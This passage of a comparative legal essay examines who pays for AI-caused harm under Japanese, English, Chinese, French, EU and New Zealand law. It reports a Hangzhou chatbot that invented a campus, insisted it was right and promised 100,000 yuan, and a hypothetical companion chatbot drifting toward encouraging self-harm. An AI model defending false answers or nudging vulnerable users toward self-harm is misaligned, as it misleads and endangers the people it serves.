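
The chance is higher if some of the better system's 10 misses were faults the other system caught, and it reaches 100% if the two systems never miss the same fault. The calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same kind of goods and that nothing else is known about the fault in question. A blade hidden behind a buckle may be harder than average for both systems to detect.

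In England or America, the claimant has to show that the better system would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so a two-thirds chance is enough. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1975 that a claimant needs "a high degree of probability", though not scientific certainty. The court did not set a percentage, but a one-in-three chance that the injury would have happened anyway may well be too much doubt. A claimant who could win in England might therefore lose in Japan with the same statistics.

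The minimum falls quickly as the systems' detection rates get closer. If the system in use had found 85% of faults, the minimum would be (15 − 10) / 15, or one third, and the percentages alone would not satisfy either test.

A claimant can add other evidence. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted that X-ray treatment had caused a patient's skin cancer, because the statistical link fitted the timing and dose and the cancer had appeared only on the irradiated skin. AI inspection also offers evidence that human inspection does not. If the company kept the X-ray image, an expert can run it through the better system and see whether it finds the blade. This removes much of the statistical problem, so courts have good reason to be strict with companies that fail to keep such records.

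Where no such evidence exists, a court could award damages in proportion to the probability. Some Japanese courts did this for people who said they had Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning caused by factory waste. In 1994 the Osaka District Court put some claimants' chances of having the disease at 40%, 30%, 20% or 15%, depending on their symptoms, and awarded them that share of a base amount. Under this method, someone who lost 9 million yen because of the missed fault would receive 6 million. METI thinks the method applies narrowly, because it came from pollution cases in which the medical evidence was inconclusive. But some members of the study group would not rule it out for AI when statistics are the only evidence.

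The choice of rule also affects how much careless companies pay. Suppose each of the 30 missed faults injures one person, who loses 1 million yen, and the better system would have prevented 20 of the injuries. Under the "more likely than not" test, all 30 people can win, so the company pays 30 million yen. If a court considers a two-thirds probability too low, the company pays nothing. With proportional damages it pays 20 million yen, which equals the harm its carelessness caused. Proportional damages still compensate 10 people who would have been hurt anyway, and give the other 20 a third less than they lost. But that seems a smaller fault than letting a careless company pay nothing.

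### The English statement

The English counterpart is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms, published on 7 July 2026, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the Taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). As in Japan, the courts will make the final decisions.

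A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce considers the common law flexible enough to deal with AI. Where no contract settles the matter, negligence will usually apply. The Taskforce asks who in the supply chain owed the injured person a duty of care, rather than sorting AI into two classes. A radiologist owes a duty to the patient with or without AI. The developer of a tool for reading scans may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. A company that makes a general-purpose model probably owes no such duty, because it can hardly foresee every use. *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, adds that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

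The English approach seems stricter about human oversight. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects that a professional who fails to keep a "human in the loop" will probably be negligent. In Japan, a firm need not check each output if its system qualifies as substitutive. The English remark is about professionals such as doctors and lawyers, while the Japanese rule covers systems that have already proved reliable, so the difference may be smaller than it seems. Still, the Japanese guidance gives clearer protection to a company that wants to automate inspection completely.

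English law can also hold some organizations liable without finding a careless person. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence, but Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that this rule cannot make anyone liable for an AI system's own actions, because the system is not a legal person. However, some organizations owe a "non-delegable duty", which they cannot escape by giving the work to somebody else. Hospitals owe this duty to their patients. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust (a public body that runs hospitals) where a fault in a diagnostic tool harms a patient. The Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. According to Mills & Reeve, the consultation draft did not include this discussion.

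The Taskforce expects the ordinary test for causation to work in many cases. A&O Shearman notes that judges can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and that experts could run simulations to compare different inputs or safeguards. If proof is systematically impossible, a court might extend *Fairchild*, a 2002 case in which it was enough that the defendants had materially increased the risk of harm. Using a system that finds 70% of faults instead of one that finds 90% clearly increases the risk of missing a fault. But courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, and a saved image would often make it unnecessary.

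### A chatbot's false answer in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has ruled in what the judiciary described as the country's first dispute over a generative AI "hallucination" (MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026)). In 2025, a user asked a chatbot about a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot's replies maintained that the answer was correct, offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*.

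The court dismissed the claim. It held that the promise bound nobody because an AI system "lacks the capacity for civil rights". It also treated the chatbot's answers as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault and concrete damage (CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*). It found no fault by the developer. Sixth Tone reported that neither side appealed.

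One of METI's invented cases has similar facts but could end differently. A company that sells online courses uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent tells a customer that a course qualifies for a public subsidy, although the company's records show it does not, and the customer enrols. METI thinks the company may be liable, because sellers owe consumers particular care when they explain something that matters to a purchase. It would ask whether the company sent such questions to a human when the agent was not reliable enough, and whether it warned customers that the answers came from AI and could be wrong.

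The two results are consistent because the Hangzhou chatbot answered a general question about somebody else's university, while the Japanese agent spoke for a seller about the seller's own course. The English Taskforce makes a similar distinction. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court will probably treat a chatbot's statements as a company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, but is less likely to if the company makes clear that nobody reviews the output.

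### What mock jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

Judges decide civil cases in Japan, and nearly always in England. In many American injury cases, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge uses these percentages to calculate the damages. An AI system cannot be a party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put on the AI in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (November 2026).

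In the study, 199 Americans recruited online each answered questions about two of four stories, which produced 398 sets of answers. In one story, criminals use a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. The others concern a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deletes business data. Participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could revise them again.

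Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check for both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. How often their blame then moved to the victim or the user depends on the counting method. Three participants initially divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User |
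|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Shared it out in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the company should take on all of the AI's blame, the second and third participants both shifted some of it to other people. By this measure, it happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Some of the blame went to the victim in 40 of these answers and to the user in 48. If sharing the blame in proportion is acceptable, only the third participant's answer counts as a shift, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). In a state that reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, a shift that raises the victim's share from 10% to 25% cuts the damages for a $100,000 injury from $90,000 to $75,000. In a few states, a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing.

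The 73% figure warrants some caution. In the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, Nguyen and colleagues gave the company no part in causing the harm, so it is not obvious that the company should have taken on the AI's blame. They also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, and some people change their numbers whenever they are asked again. Participants worked alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. The 27% figure is safer, and even that would matter to the victims affected.

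Telling participants how fault affects damages made little difference to their answers. Some states have thresholds, such as denying damages to a victim with at least 50% of the fault. After participants learned about such a threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that wasn't told. One person lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely let victims collect their full damages from any careless company or user that helped cause the harm. That would help when blame shifts from the AI to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

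### The missed-tumour case

In Japan only doctors may diagnose patients, so the diagnostic model would almost certainly count as assistive. The court would ask whether a reasonable doctor who checked the scan would have seen the tumour. If so, the doctor who agreed with the model was probably negligent, even though the model is better than doctors on average. If managers had left doctors too little time to check, the hospital could be at fault too. If the tumour was practically invisible, nobody was careless and the patient's claim fails.

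The patient might instead argue that the hospital should never have relied on the model. With the earlier figures of 120 missed tumours per 1,000 for doctors and 80 for the model, the formula from the inspection example gives (80 − 120) / 80. This is below zero, so the statistics alone don't establish any minimum chance that a doctor would have caught this patient's tumour. A doctor would have caught 88% of the tumours the model missed if the two make mistakes independently, but might have caught none if they struggle with the same scans. The patient therefore needs independent radiologists to look at the scan, preferably without knowing what happened later.

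An English patient could rely on the hospital's non-delegable duty and would not have to show that the hospital itself was careless. But the Taskforce's example concerns a fault in the tool, and it is not clear that a model with a known error rate is faulty when it makes an expected error. English doctors also risk claims both for relying on AI and for not using it. A&O Shearman reports that a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use an AI system that would have detected a cancer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises doctors to record why they used a tool and why they agreed with its output. A doctor who approves dozens of scans an hour will struggle to do this properly.

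American patients would also usually sue the doctor, because developers have so far faced limited liability, according to AJMC (2026). Jurors seem to judge radiologists more harshly for rejecting an AI result that turns out to be correct, and may be more forgiving when the AI missed the problem too. That leniency would help the doctor in this case and weaken the patient's claim.

The delay causes a further problem if it only reduced the patient's chance of survival. Suppose it cut the chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, as in *Gregg v Scott*, an English case about a doctor who failed to refer a man with cancer. The man lost in 2005 because he would probably not have survived ten years even with prompt treatment, and the House of Lords refused to compensate the lost chance itself. Japan has a stricter test of causation, but its courts would give this patient something. They may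 award a sum for the loss of a substantial possibility of survival even when a patient cannot prove that better care would have prevented the death.

### The chatbot case

The Japanese guidance fits the chatbot case less well. In both of its classes, METI assumes that a business is using AI to do a job, and somebody who talks to a chatbot every night for months is not really delegating a job. The developer's duty to design against dangers that users cannot easily foresee or control does carry over, because a user whose mental health is getting worse is poorly placed to control such dangers.

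Whether the firm was careless would probably depend on timing. METI discusses a screening system that becomes biased only after its launch. The developer is not negligent at first, but may become negligent once monitoring reveals the bias, or if it does no monitoring. Similarly, a chatbot firm might have a good defence against a claim by the first injured user, but a much weaker one after a hundred users have shown the same warning signs.

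The Hangzhou court required fault and concrete damage. Medical records of a psychiatric illness should prove concrete damage, so a Chinese claim would depend mainly on proving fault. In England, the user would need a recognized psychiatric illness, because distress alone is not enough. The rules on false statements would not help much, since the harm comes from months of conversation, so the user would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. A firm that sells a chatbot as a companion can foresee emotional dependence far more easily than the maker of the general-purpose model it runs on.

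American claimants have sued over companion chatbots. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and a related lawsuit to construct a hypothetical case in which a chatbot gradually drifts towards encouraging self-harm without anyone telling it to. The developer will say that it could not have predicted that conversation. One answer is that it could have predicted conversations of that kind. That may be enough to establish a duty of care, but Yao argues that it does not settle how to divide the fault between developer and user. California's AB 316 stops developers and users of AI from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself, though they can still argue that they were careful or that something else caused the harm.

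Yao would make the conversation log the main evidence. That would give the user an advantage over most people injured by AI, because the log records exactly what the chatbot wrote and when the user began to show signs of illness. But it cannot show how ill the user would have become without the chatbot. To decide that, a court would have to rely on psychiatrists, who may disagree, and a Japanese claimant would again have to meet the stricter standard of proof.

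## Liability without fault that still needs a defendant

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness may still win under a rule that makes carelessness irrelevant. French law makes people liable for harm caused by things in their keeping. France and Japan have special laws for motor vehicles, and the European Union makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. These rules set out in advance who must pay, but the claimant can still lose because the defendant did not control the AI system, or because a model that is usually right may not count as defective.

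### Things in one's keeping

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for harm done by things in their *garde*, or keeping. The drafters of 1804 probably meant these words only to introduce the rules on animals and collapsing buildings, but judges turned them into a general rule once industrial accidents became common. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, relied on them to hold a tugboat owner liable after a hidden construction fault caused the engine to explode, killing a mechanic. In 1930, in the case of a girl run over by a lorry, it held that a keeper cannot escape liability by proving that they took care or that the cause is unknown.

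The victim has to prove the injury and show that the thing played an active part in it. Courts presume an active part if the thing was moving and touched the victim. If it was still, the victim must show that something was wrong with its position or condition. The keeper can argue in defence that the harm was caused by an outside event nobody could have foreseen or resisted. A defect in the thing does not count as an outside event, so a software error would not be a defence. The victim's carelessness can reduce the award.

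The keeper is whoever has the "use, direction and control" of the thing. That definition comes from a 1941 case in which a thief took a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The court held that the doctor still owned the car but was no longer its keeper.

Control of a remotely updated system is split between its operator and its developer. The operator of a self-driving taxi service decides where and when its cars go, while the developer decides how they behave and can change that overnight. French judges faced a similar division in a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders. They distinguished the keeping of a thing's behaviour, which belongs to whoever handles it, from the keeping of its structure, which may stay with the manufacturer. This distinction seems to fit AI well, and remote updates make it easier to argue that the developer is still the keeper of the structure.

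In 2018 the Cour de cassation held that a claim against a producer as keeper of the structure is a claim about a defect, so the victim must use the product liability rules. Article 1242 is therefore mainly useful against operators. An operator will reply that it did not control the model because it could not inspect or alter it. If a court accepted that, the victim would have no keeper to sue and would have to prove a defect. A court could avoid this by treating the decision to run the system, and the power to stop it, as enough control.

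It is also unsettled whether software is a "thing". The question matters for a chatbot or a program that reads scans, but hardly matters when software moves a machine, because the machine is certainly a thing. Article 1242 does not mention physical form, but nearly all the cases concern physical objects, and a reform bill that the justice ministry drafted in 2017, which Parliament has not adopted, would have limited the rule to them. A chatbot's user would face another obstacle, because French law generally bars tort claims over something the parties' contract covers, and most users have accepted terms of service.

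### Keepers and operators of vehicles

For road accidents, a law of July 1985 replaced Article 1242. It requires only that a motor vehicle was "involved" in the accident, which is easier to prove than causation. The driver or keeper cannot plead an unforeseeable event or blame a third party. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover in full for bodily injury even if they were careless, unless their fault was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident. Victims under 16 or over 70, and severely disabled people, lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the injury. Insurance is compulsory, and a guarantee fund pays if the vehicle was uninsured or nobody can identify it.

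Drivers get less protection, since their own fault can reduce or remove their compensation. A driverless taxi has only passengers, so everyone on board gets the stronger protection. Someone at the wheel of a private car in automated mode may still count as a driver. If that car hits a tree, with no other vehicle involved, the driver has nobody to claim from under the 1985 law. Unless the driver has bought personal accident cover, the remaining option is to sue the manufacturer.

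Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 makes a person who operates a car for their own benefit liable for death or bodily injury. The operator can escape only by proving all of the following:

- neither the operator nor the driver was careless,
- the victim or a third party was at fault,
- the car had no defect in its structure or functioning.

This is formally a presumption of fault with extra conditions, but in practice it is close to strict liability, because the operator has to pay if the cause remains unclear. For example, a taxi operator that cannot get the developer's test results will struggle to prove that the driving system had no defect, so the victim wins.

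An expert group at the transport ministry recommended in 2018 that Japan keep this arrangement for automated cars, with insurers paying victims first and then claiming from manufacturers where appropriate. An insurer with thousands of similar claims can afford experts and may see a pattern that no single family could. If it cannot prove a defect, the victim has still been paid, and the insurer bears the loss and eventually passes it on to the people who pay premiums.

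The Japanese Act covers only bodily harm. Its compulsory insurance pays at most 30 million yen for a death, so a family with larger losses depends on the operator's other insurance or its own funds. More importantly, both countries' laws apply only to vehicles, and no similar rule exists for hospital software or chatbots.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is much broader. It replaces a 1985 directive whose wording left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for it.

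The claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. The injury can be psychological if it is medically recognized, affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. This removes an obstacle for the user in the chatbot case. Some other losses that AI can cause, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, are not grounds for a claim on their own.

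The manufacturer of the product is liable, as is the maker of any defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If there is neither, a warehousing and delivery firm is liable. A distributor is liable if it fails to name someone further up the supply chain within a month of being asked. These rules help victims when a foreign developer has no assets in Europe. But a company that merely operates an AI system, such as a hospital or taxi firm, is not liable under them unless it acts as a manufacturer, for example by building its own model or substantially modifying someone else's.

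The European Union also changed the rules of evidence, which were the weak point of the old system. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents or present the material in an understandable form. Judges can protect trade secrets but need not refuse disclosure because of them. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the international law firm Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that this goes beyond what its courts could previously order.

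The court must presume a defect in three situations: the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the product obviously malfunctioned. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A taxi that drives into someone at a crossing in daylight might qualify too. A misread scan probably would not, since competent doctors also misread scans.

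Another presumption was written with machine learning in mind. If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The claimant can establish that difficulty without explaining how the AI works. In the Japanese example of the missed cutter blade, a two-thirds chance that a better system would have prevented the injury might not have been enough, but under this rule a two-thirds chance that a defect caused the injury ought to be enough.

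The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot escape liability through a contract that excludes it, or by blaming a third party such as a hacker who exploited a weakness that made the product defective. It also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale through software it still controls, including updates and continued learning, and being able to send updates counts as control. A developer with remote access is therefore easier to sue under the directive, even though that access makes the keeper hard to identify under French law.

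### Can a model that rarely errs be defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test works well for a bottle that explodes, because that bottle differs from all the bottles that did not. Copies of a learned model, however, are identical, and the copy that missed a tumour worked exactly like the copies that found others, so the claimant has to argue that the whole design is unsafe.

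The 1985 directive used much the same test of expected safety, and two English cases applied it with opposite results. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that between 1% and 3% of donated blood was infected, but for part of the period no test could show which bags were infected. The judge held that the infected bags were defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), patients whose artificial hips had failed early lost their case because they could not prove that the design failed abnormally often. The judge required this proof because any artificial hip can fail.

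The hip case is the closer comparison for a missed tumour, because the product is the model and not each result, although the patient would like the wrong result to count as an infected bag. Suppose again that doctors miss 120 tumours in every 1,000 and the model misses 80. The developer will say that the public can't expect more safety than the best available method provides. If a rival model misses only 60, the developer can still point to the European Union's directive, which states that a better product on the market does not, on its own, make the older one defective.

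The claimant would then have to show that the developer could have made the model safer, perhaps by training it on more varied scans or by referring more doubtful cases to doctors. A negligence trial would involve the same questions, experts and documents, so this requirement partly reintroduces fault. The developer's ignorance and good intentions are still irrelevant, a warning cannot excuse an unsafe design, and the presumptions help the claimant, but a careful developer with a good model will often win.

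Claimants have some replies under the directive. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, and a diagnostic model seems to be a similar kind of product. But these are only factors to weigh, so a smoke alarm that misses one fire in a thousand may still be as safe as anyone can expect.

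Making developers pay for every error, while hospitals pay only for doctors' negligent ones, could make the safer method more expensive. Suppose that doctors miss 120 of every 1,000 tumours, 30 of them negligently, that a model misses 80, and that each late diagnosis costs the patient €100,000. A hospital that uses doctors would pay €3 million. The model would harm 40 fewer patients, but its developer would pay €8 million and probably pass that on to hospitals. This is a good argument against a stricter rule for machines alone. However, the hospital pays less for the doctors' misses only because 90 of their patients bear €9 million of losses themselves.

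The development risk defence also brings back a weaker form of fault. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A developer that has measured an 8% error rate can hardly use this defence just because it could not tell which scans the model would misread. The defence is more useful when the model behaves in a new way that no test had revealed. The preamble to the European Union's directive refers to knowledge during the whole time the manufacturer controls the product, so the defence should weaken once user reports or research reveal the problem. Article 11 is less clear, because it mentions the time of release as an alternative.

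Countries can remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A chatbot with an undiscoverable defect could therefore cause the same harm in Finland and Germany, and only the user in Finland would be compensated.

### The deadline of 9 December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market on or after that date. The original text left out 9 December itself, but a correction added it.

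Reed Smith reported in August 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) reports that the Bundestag passed its law in October and that it applies from the deadline. Austria's government consulted on its draft until 12 November but had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

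France was among the seven in August. It was also late with the 1985 directive, which it adopted only in 1998, according to a Paris Bar report, *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026).

Delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a victim cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Until a late country implements the directive, its courts must apply the old national rules, reading them in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. A judge might be able to read "product" as including software, but could hardly invent a new presumption of defect.

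Older products stay under the old rules everywhere. However, a chatbot already in use can come under the new rules in the European Union, which treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change came from an update or from the system's own learning. A new underlying model that changes what the chatbot does and increases the risk would probably count as a substantial modification, while a minor fix would not. In early cases, lawyers may argue at length about which version a person was using.

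In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have applied to operators and users as well as developers, so it could have helped a patient suing a hospital. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

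Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, described the withdrawal as "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the Union's safety law for AI, was already a full rulebook. But safety rules and liability rules serve different purposes. A regulator can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but none of that money has to go to the person who was hurt.

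### Google's AI summaries in Munich

A court in Munich identified a defendant more directly, by treating an AI's words as the company's own. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription schemes after confusing them with other firms. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*).

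Search engines in Germany have long had some protection from liability because they mostly point to what other people have written. The court denied Google this protection for three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The summaries used their own wording, they made claims found in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave the victims without a remedy. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. DW reports that the judges rejected this argument because readers could understand the summary on its own and saw no sign that it was unreliable.

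*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google had announced an appeal. In a statement quoted by Security Management, the company said the "overwhelming majority" of its AI responses were accurate. That would be a reasonable start to a defence under the defect test, where a court looks at the safety of the whole system. It is much less useful in a dispute over one false statement, just as a newspaper cannot defend a libel by pointing to its accurate articles.

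German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding fault, but damages generally require fault, so the ruling does not mean that Google must pay for every error. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, none of which goes to the publishers. The publishers could not have used the product liability directive either, because it compensates only natural persons.

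### Who remains unpaid

| Rule | Pedestrian case | Missed-tumour case | Chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| French keeper liability | Replaced by the 1985 law | Does not apply to medical care | Probably unavailable |
| French traffic law of 1985 | The operator's insurer pays | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Japan's vehicle law | The operator pays unless it can prove all three points | Does not apply | Does not apply |
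| EU product liability | The manufacturer pays if the taxi was defective | The developer pays if the model was defective | The developer pays if the chatbot was defective and caused the illness |

The pedestrian's family does best. In France, the family would lose only if her own inexcusable fault was the sole cause, as it might be if she had run across a motorway. In Japan, the operator avoids liability only if it can show that it took care, that she or a third party was at fault, and that there was no defect. If she was walking properly over a crossing, the operator will probably have to pay.

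The patient is the most likely to go unpaid. French law makes doctors and hospitals liable for fault, with an exception for defective health products. The exception is stronger in public hospitals, which must pay for injuries from defective equipment even if they were careful. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice allowed France to keep that rule, in a case about a 13-year-old boy burned by a heated mattress during surgery at a hospital in Besançon. The mattress was plainly defective, but a model that misses fewer tumours than doctors may not be. In that case, neither the hospital nor the developer owes the patient anything under these rules. The patient has a much better claim if the disclosed test results show that the model performs badly on a group such as patients with dense breast tissue, because an excellent average does not make it safe for them.

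The chatbot user's case falls somewhere between the other two. The developer may argue that the harm came from words, and the directive does not treat information as a product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different because it is software and generates its words in response to the user. The claim would concern its behaviour over several months, which is easier to describe as a design defect than one misread scan.

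Courts must also consider foreseeable use and the needs of the people a product is meant for, so the developer of a companion chatbot should expect some lonely or unwell users. The presumption of causation may not help the first claimants much, because it applies when an injury is typical of a defect, and judges will decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, of which there are few. The user can still rely on the lower standard of proof for technically complex cases, but must show that the chatbot was a likely cause of the illness, and a long psychiatric history would make that difficult.

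## New Zealand's accident compensation scheme and AI-caused injury

French, Japanese and European liability rules all require a defendant. In New Zealand, an injured person usually claims from a public insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), instead of suing. If ACC accepts that the scheme covers the injury, it pays for treatment and replaces most of the lost earnings, even if nobody was at fault. In exchange, the injured person loses the right to sue for compensation. The scheme works well for some AI-caused injuries but excludes others, to which the ordinary law of negligence applies.

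### The Woodhouse Report

In 1966 the government asked a royal commission, chaired by the judge Owen Woodhouse, to examine compensation for injuries at work. Its report of December 1967 dealt with accidents of every kind. At the time, an injured New Zealander could sue for negligence, claim workers' compensation after an accident at work, or apply for means-tested welfare. Woodhouse compared the negligence action to a lottery, because one person could get full damages while another with the same injury got nothing, depending on whether they could find a careless person to sue. The commission also found that administration absorbed more than 40% of the money flowing into the system.

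These figures counted against Holmes's expectation that private insurers would be cheaper than the state. Woodhouse also argued that it is fair to share the burden of injuries from activities such as driving and factory work, because everyone gains from them and they injure a predictable number of people each year. He wanted everyone to help support the "random but statistically necessary victims", a description that fits the missed-tumour patient fairly well.

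Parliament adopted much of the plan in 1972. A new government extended it to people without earnings, such as children and housewives, before the scheme began on 1 April 1974.

The scheme's survival has two common explanations. One is that it replaced tort law for personal injury, so employers, drivers and doctors no longer had to fear most lawsuits, and few lawyers had an interest in bringing them back. The law firm Duncan Cotterill, in *Managing legal risk beyond ACC*, notes that people often call this exchange a "social contract". The other explanation is that the scheme is community insurance. Almost everybody contributes and anyone can claim, whether they fall at work, on a rugby field or in the bath, so a great many voters have benefited.

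In 1992 New Zealand's Parliament narrowed the accident compensation scheme because of worries about its cost. Damages claims had been declining for years, but the lawyer John Miller records that they then increased substantially. In 1999 another government let private insurers compete to cover workplace accidents, and its successor ended this after a year. The ban on suing over injuries the scheme covers survived both changes, so it seems more durable than the public monopoly. But it keeps people out of court only while coverage stays broad, because they can sue over any injury Parliament removes from the scheme.

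### What the scheme covers

Under the *Accident Compensation Act 2001*, a claimant must show that the injury is of a recognized kind and happened in one of the ways the Act lists. Personal injury mainly means death or physical injury, including sprains. An accident is usually a specific event in which an outside force acts on the body, such as a fall or a collision. The definition also includes burns, swallowing something harmful on a specific occasion, and absorbing a chemical through the skin over a period of up to a month. It does not matter whether the claimant or anyone else was careless.

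The scheme doesn't cover most illness, apart from disease caused by work or medical treatment. Someone who loses a leg in a car crash gets up to 80% of her earnings, while someone who loses one to diabetes has to rely on public hospitals and means-tested welfare. New Zealanders therefore still argue about what caused an injury or illness, though they argue much less about fault than people elsewhere.

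Medical injuries have their own rules. From 1992 to 2005 a patient had to prove either an error that amounted to negligence or a rare and severe mishap, so for 13 years part of the no-fault scheme depended on fault. Since July 2005, patients have had to prove a "treatment injury". It must meet these conditions:

- The patient was seeking treatment from a registered health professional, or receiving it from one or at the direction of one.
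- The treatment caused the injury.
- The injury was not a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of the treatment.

"Treatment" has a wide meaning that includes a diagnosis, a failure to treat in time, the failure of a device or tool, and the administrative systems that support the work. The scheme does not cover an injury if the patient's underlying condition wholly or substantially caused it, if it was due solely to a decision about allocating resources, or if the patient unreasonably delayed consent. A disappointing result does not by itself qualify for cover.

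The limits are tightest for mental injury, which must be a clinically significant dysfunction. The scheme covers it if it results from the claimant's own physical injury, from one of a list of mainly sexual offences, or from a sudden event at work. The claimant must have been physically close to the work event, and the Act expressly excludes events seen on television or heard about by telephone.

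### Benefits and levies

Weekly compensation is up to 80% of previous earnings, according to the financial website Calculate.co.nz (2026). ACC pays nothing for the first week, but the employer must cover that week if the accident happened at work. The minimum for a full-time worker is 766.40 New Zealand dollars a week (ACC's *Changes to client payments from 1 April 2026*). The maximum has been $2,466.20 since July (Libatique, 2026, *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*). That is 80% of a salary of about $160,000, so a surgeon who earned $300,000 would get about 43% of their previous earnings. ACC also pays for rehabilitation and help at home, and it pays a lump sum for serious permanent impairment but nothing separately for grief.

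Employers and self-employed people pay levies that depend on the risks of their industry. Employees pay a levy on their wages, vehicle owners pay through registration and petrol, and taxpayers cover people who have no earnings. The average motor vehicle levy for 2026/27 is $131.94 and will rise to $141.69 the following year (Calculate.co.nz's *NZ ACC levy rates*). Workers' levies and taxes fund the cover for treatment injuries. A foreign company that makes diagnostic software and has no staff in New Zealand pays nothing towards this cover, which may weaken its incentive to be careful.

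### The statutory bar

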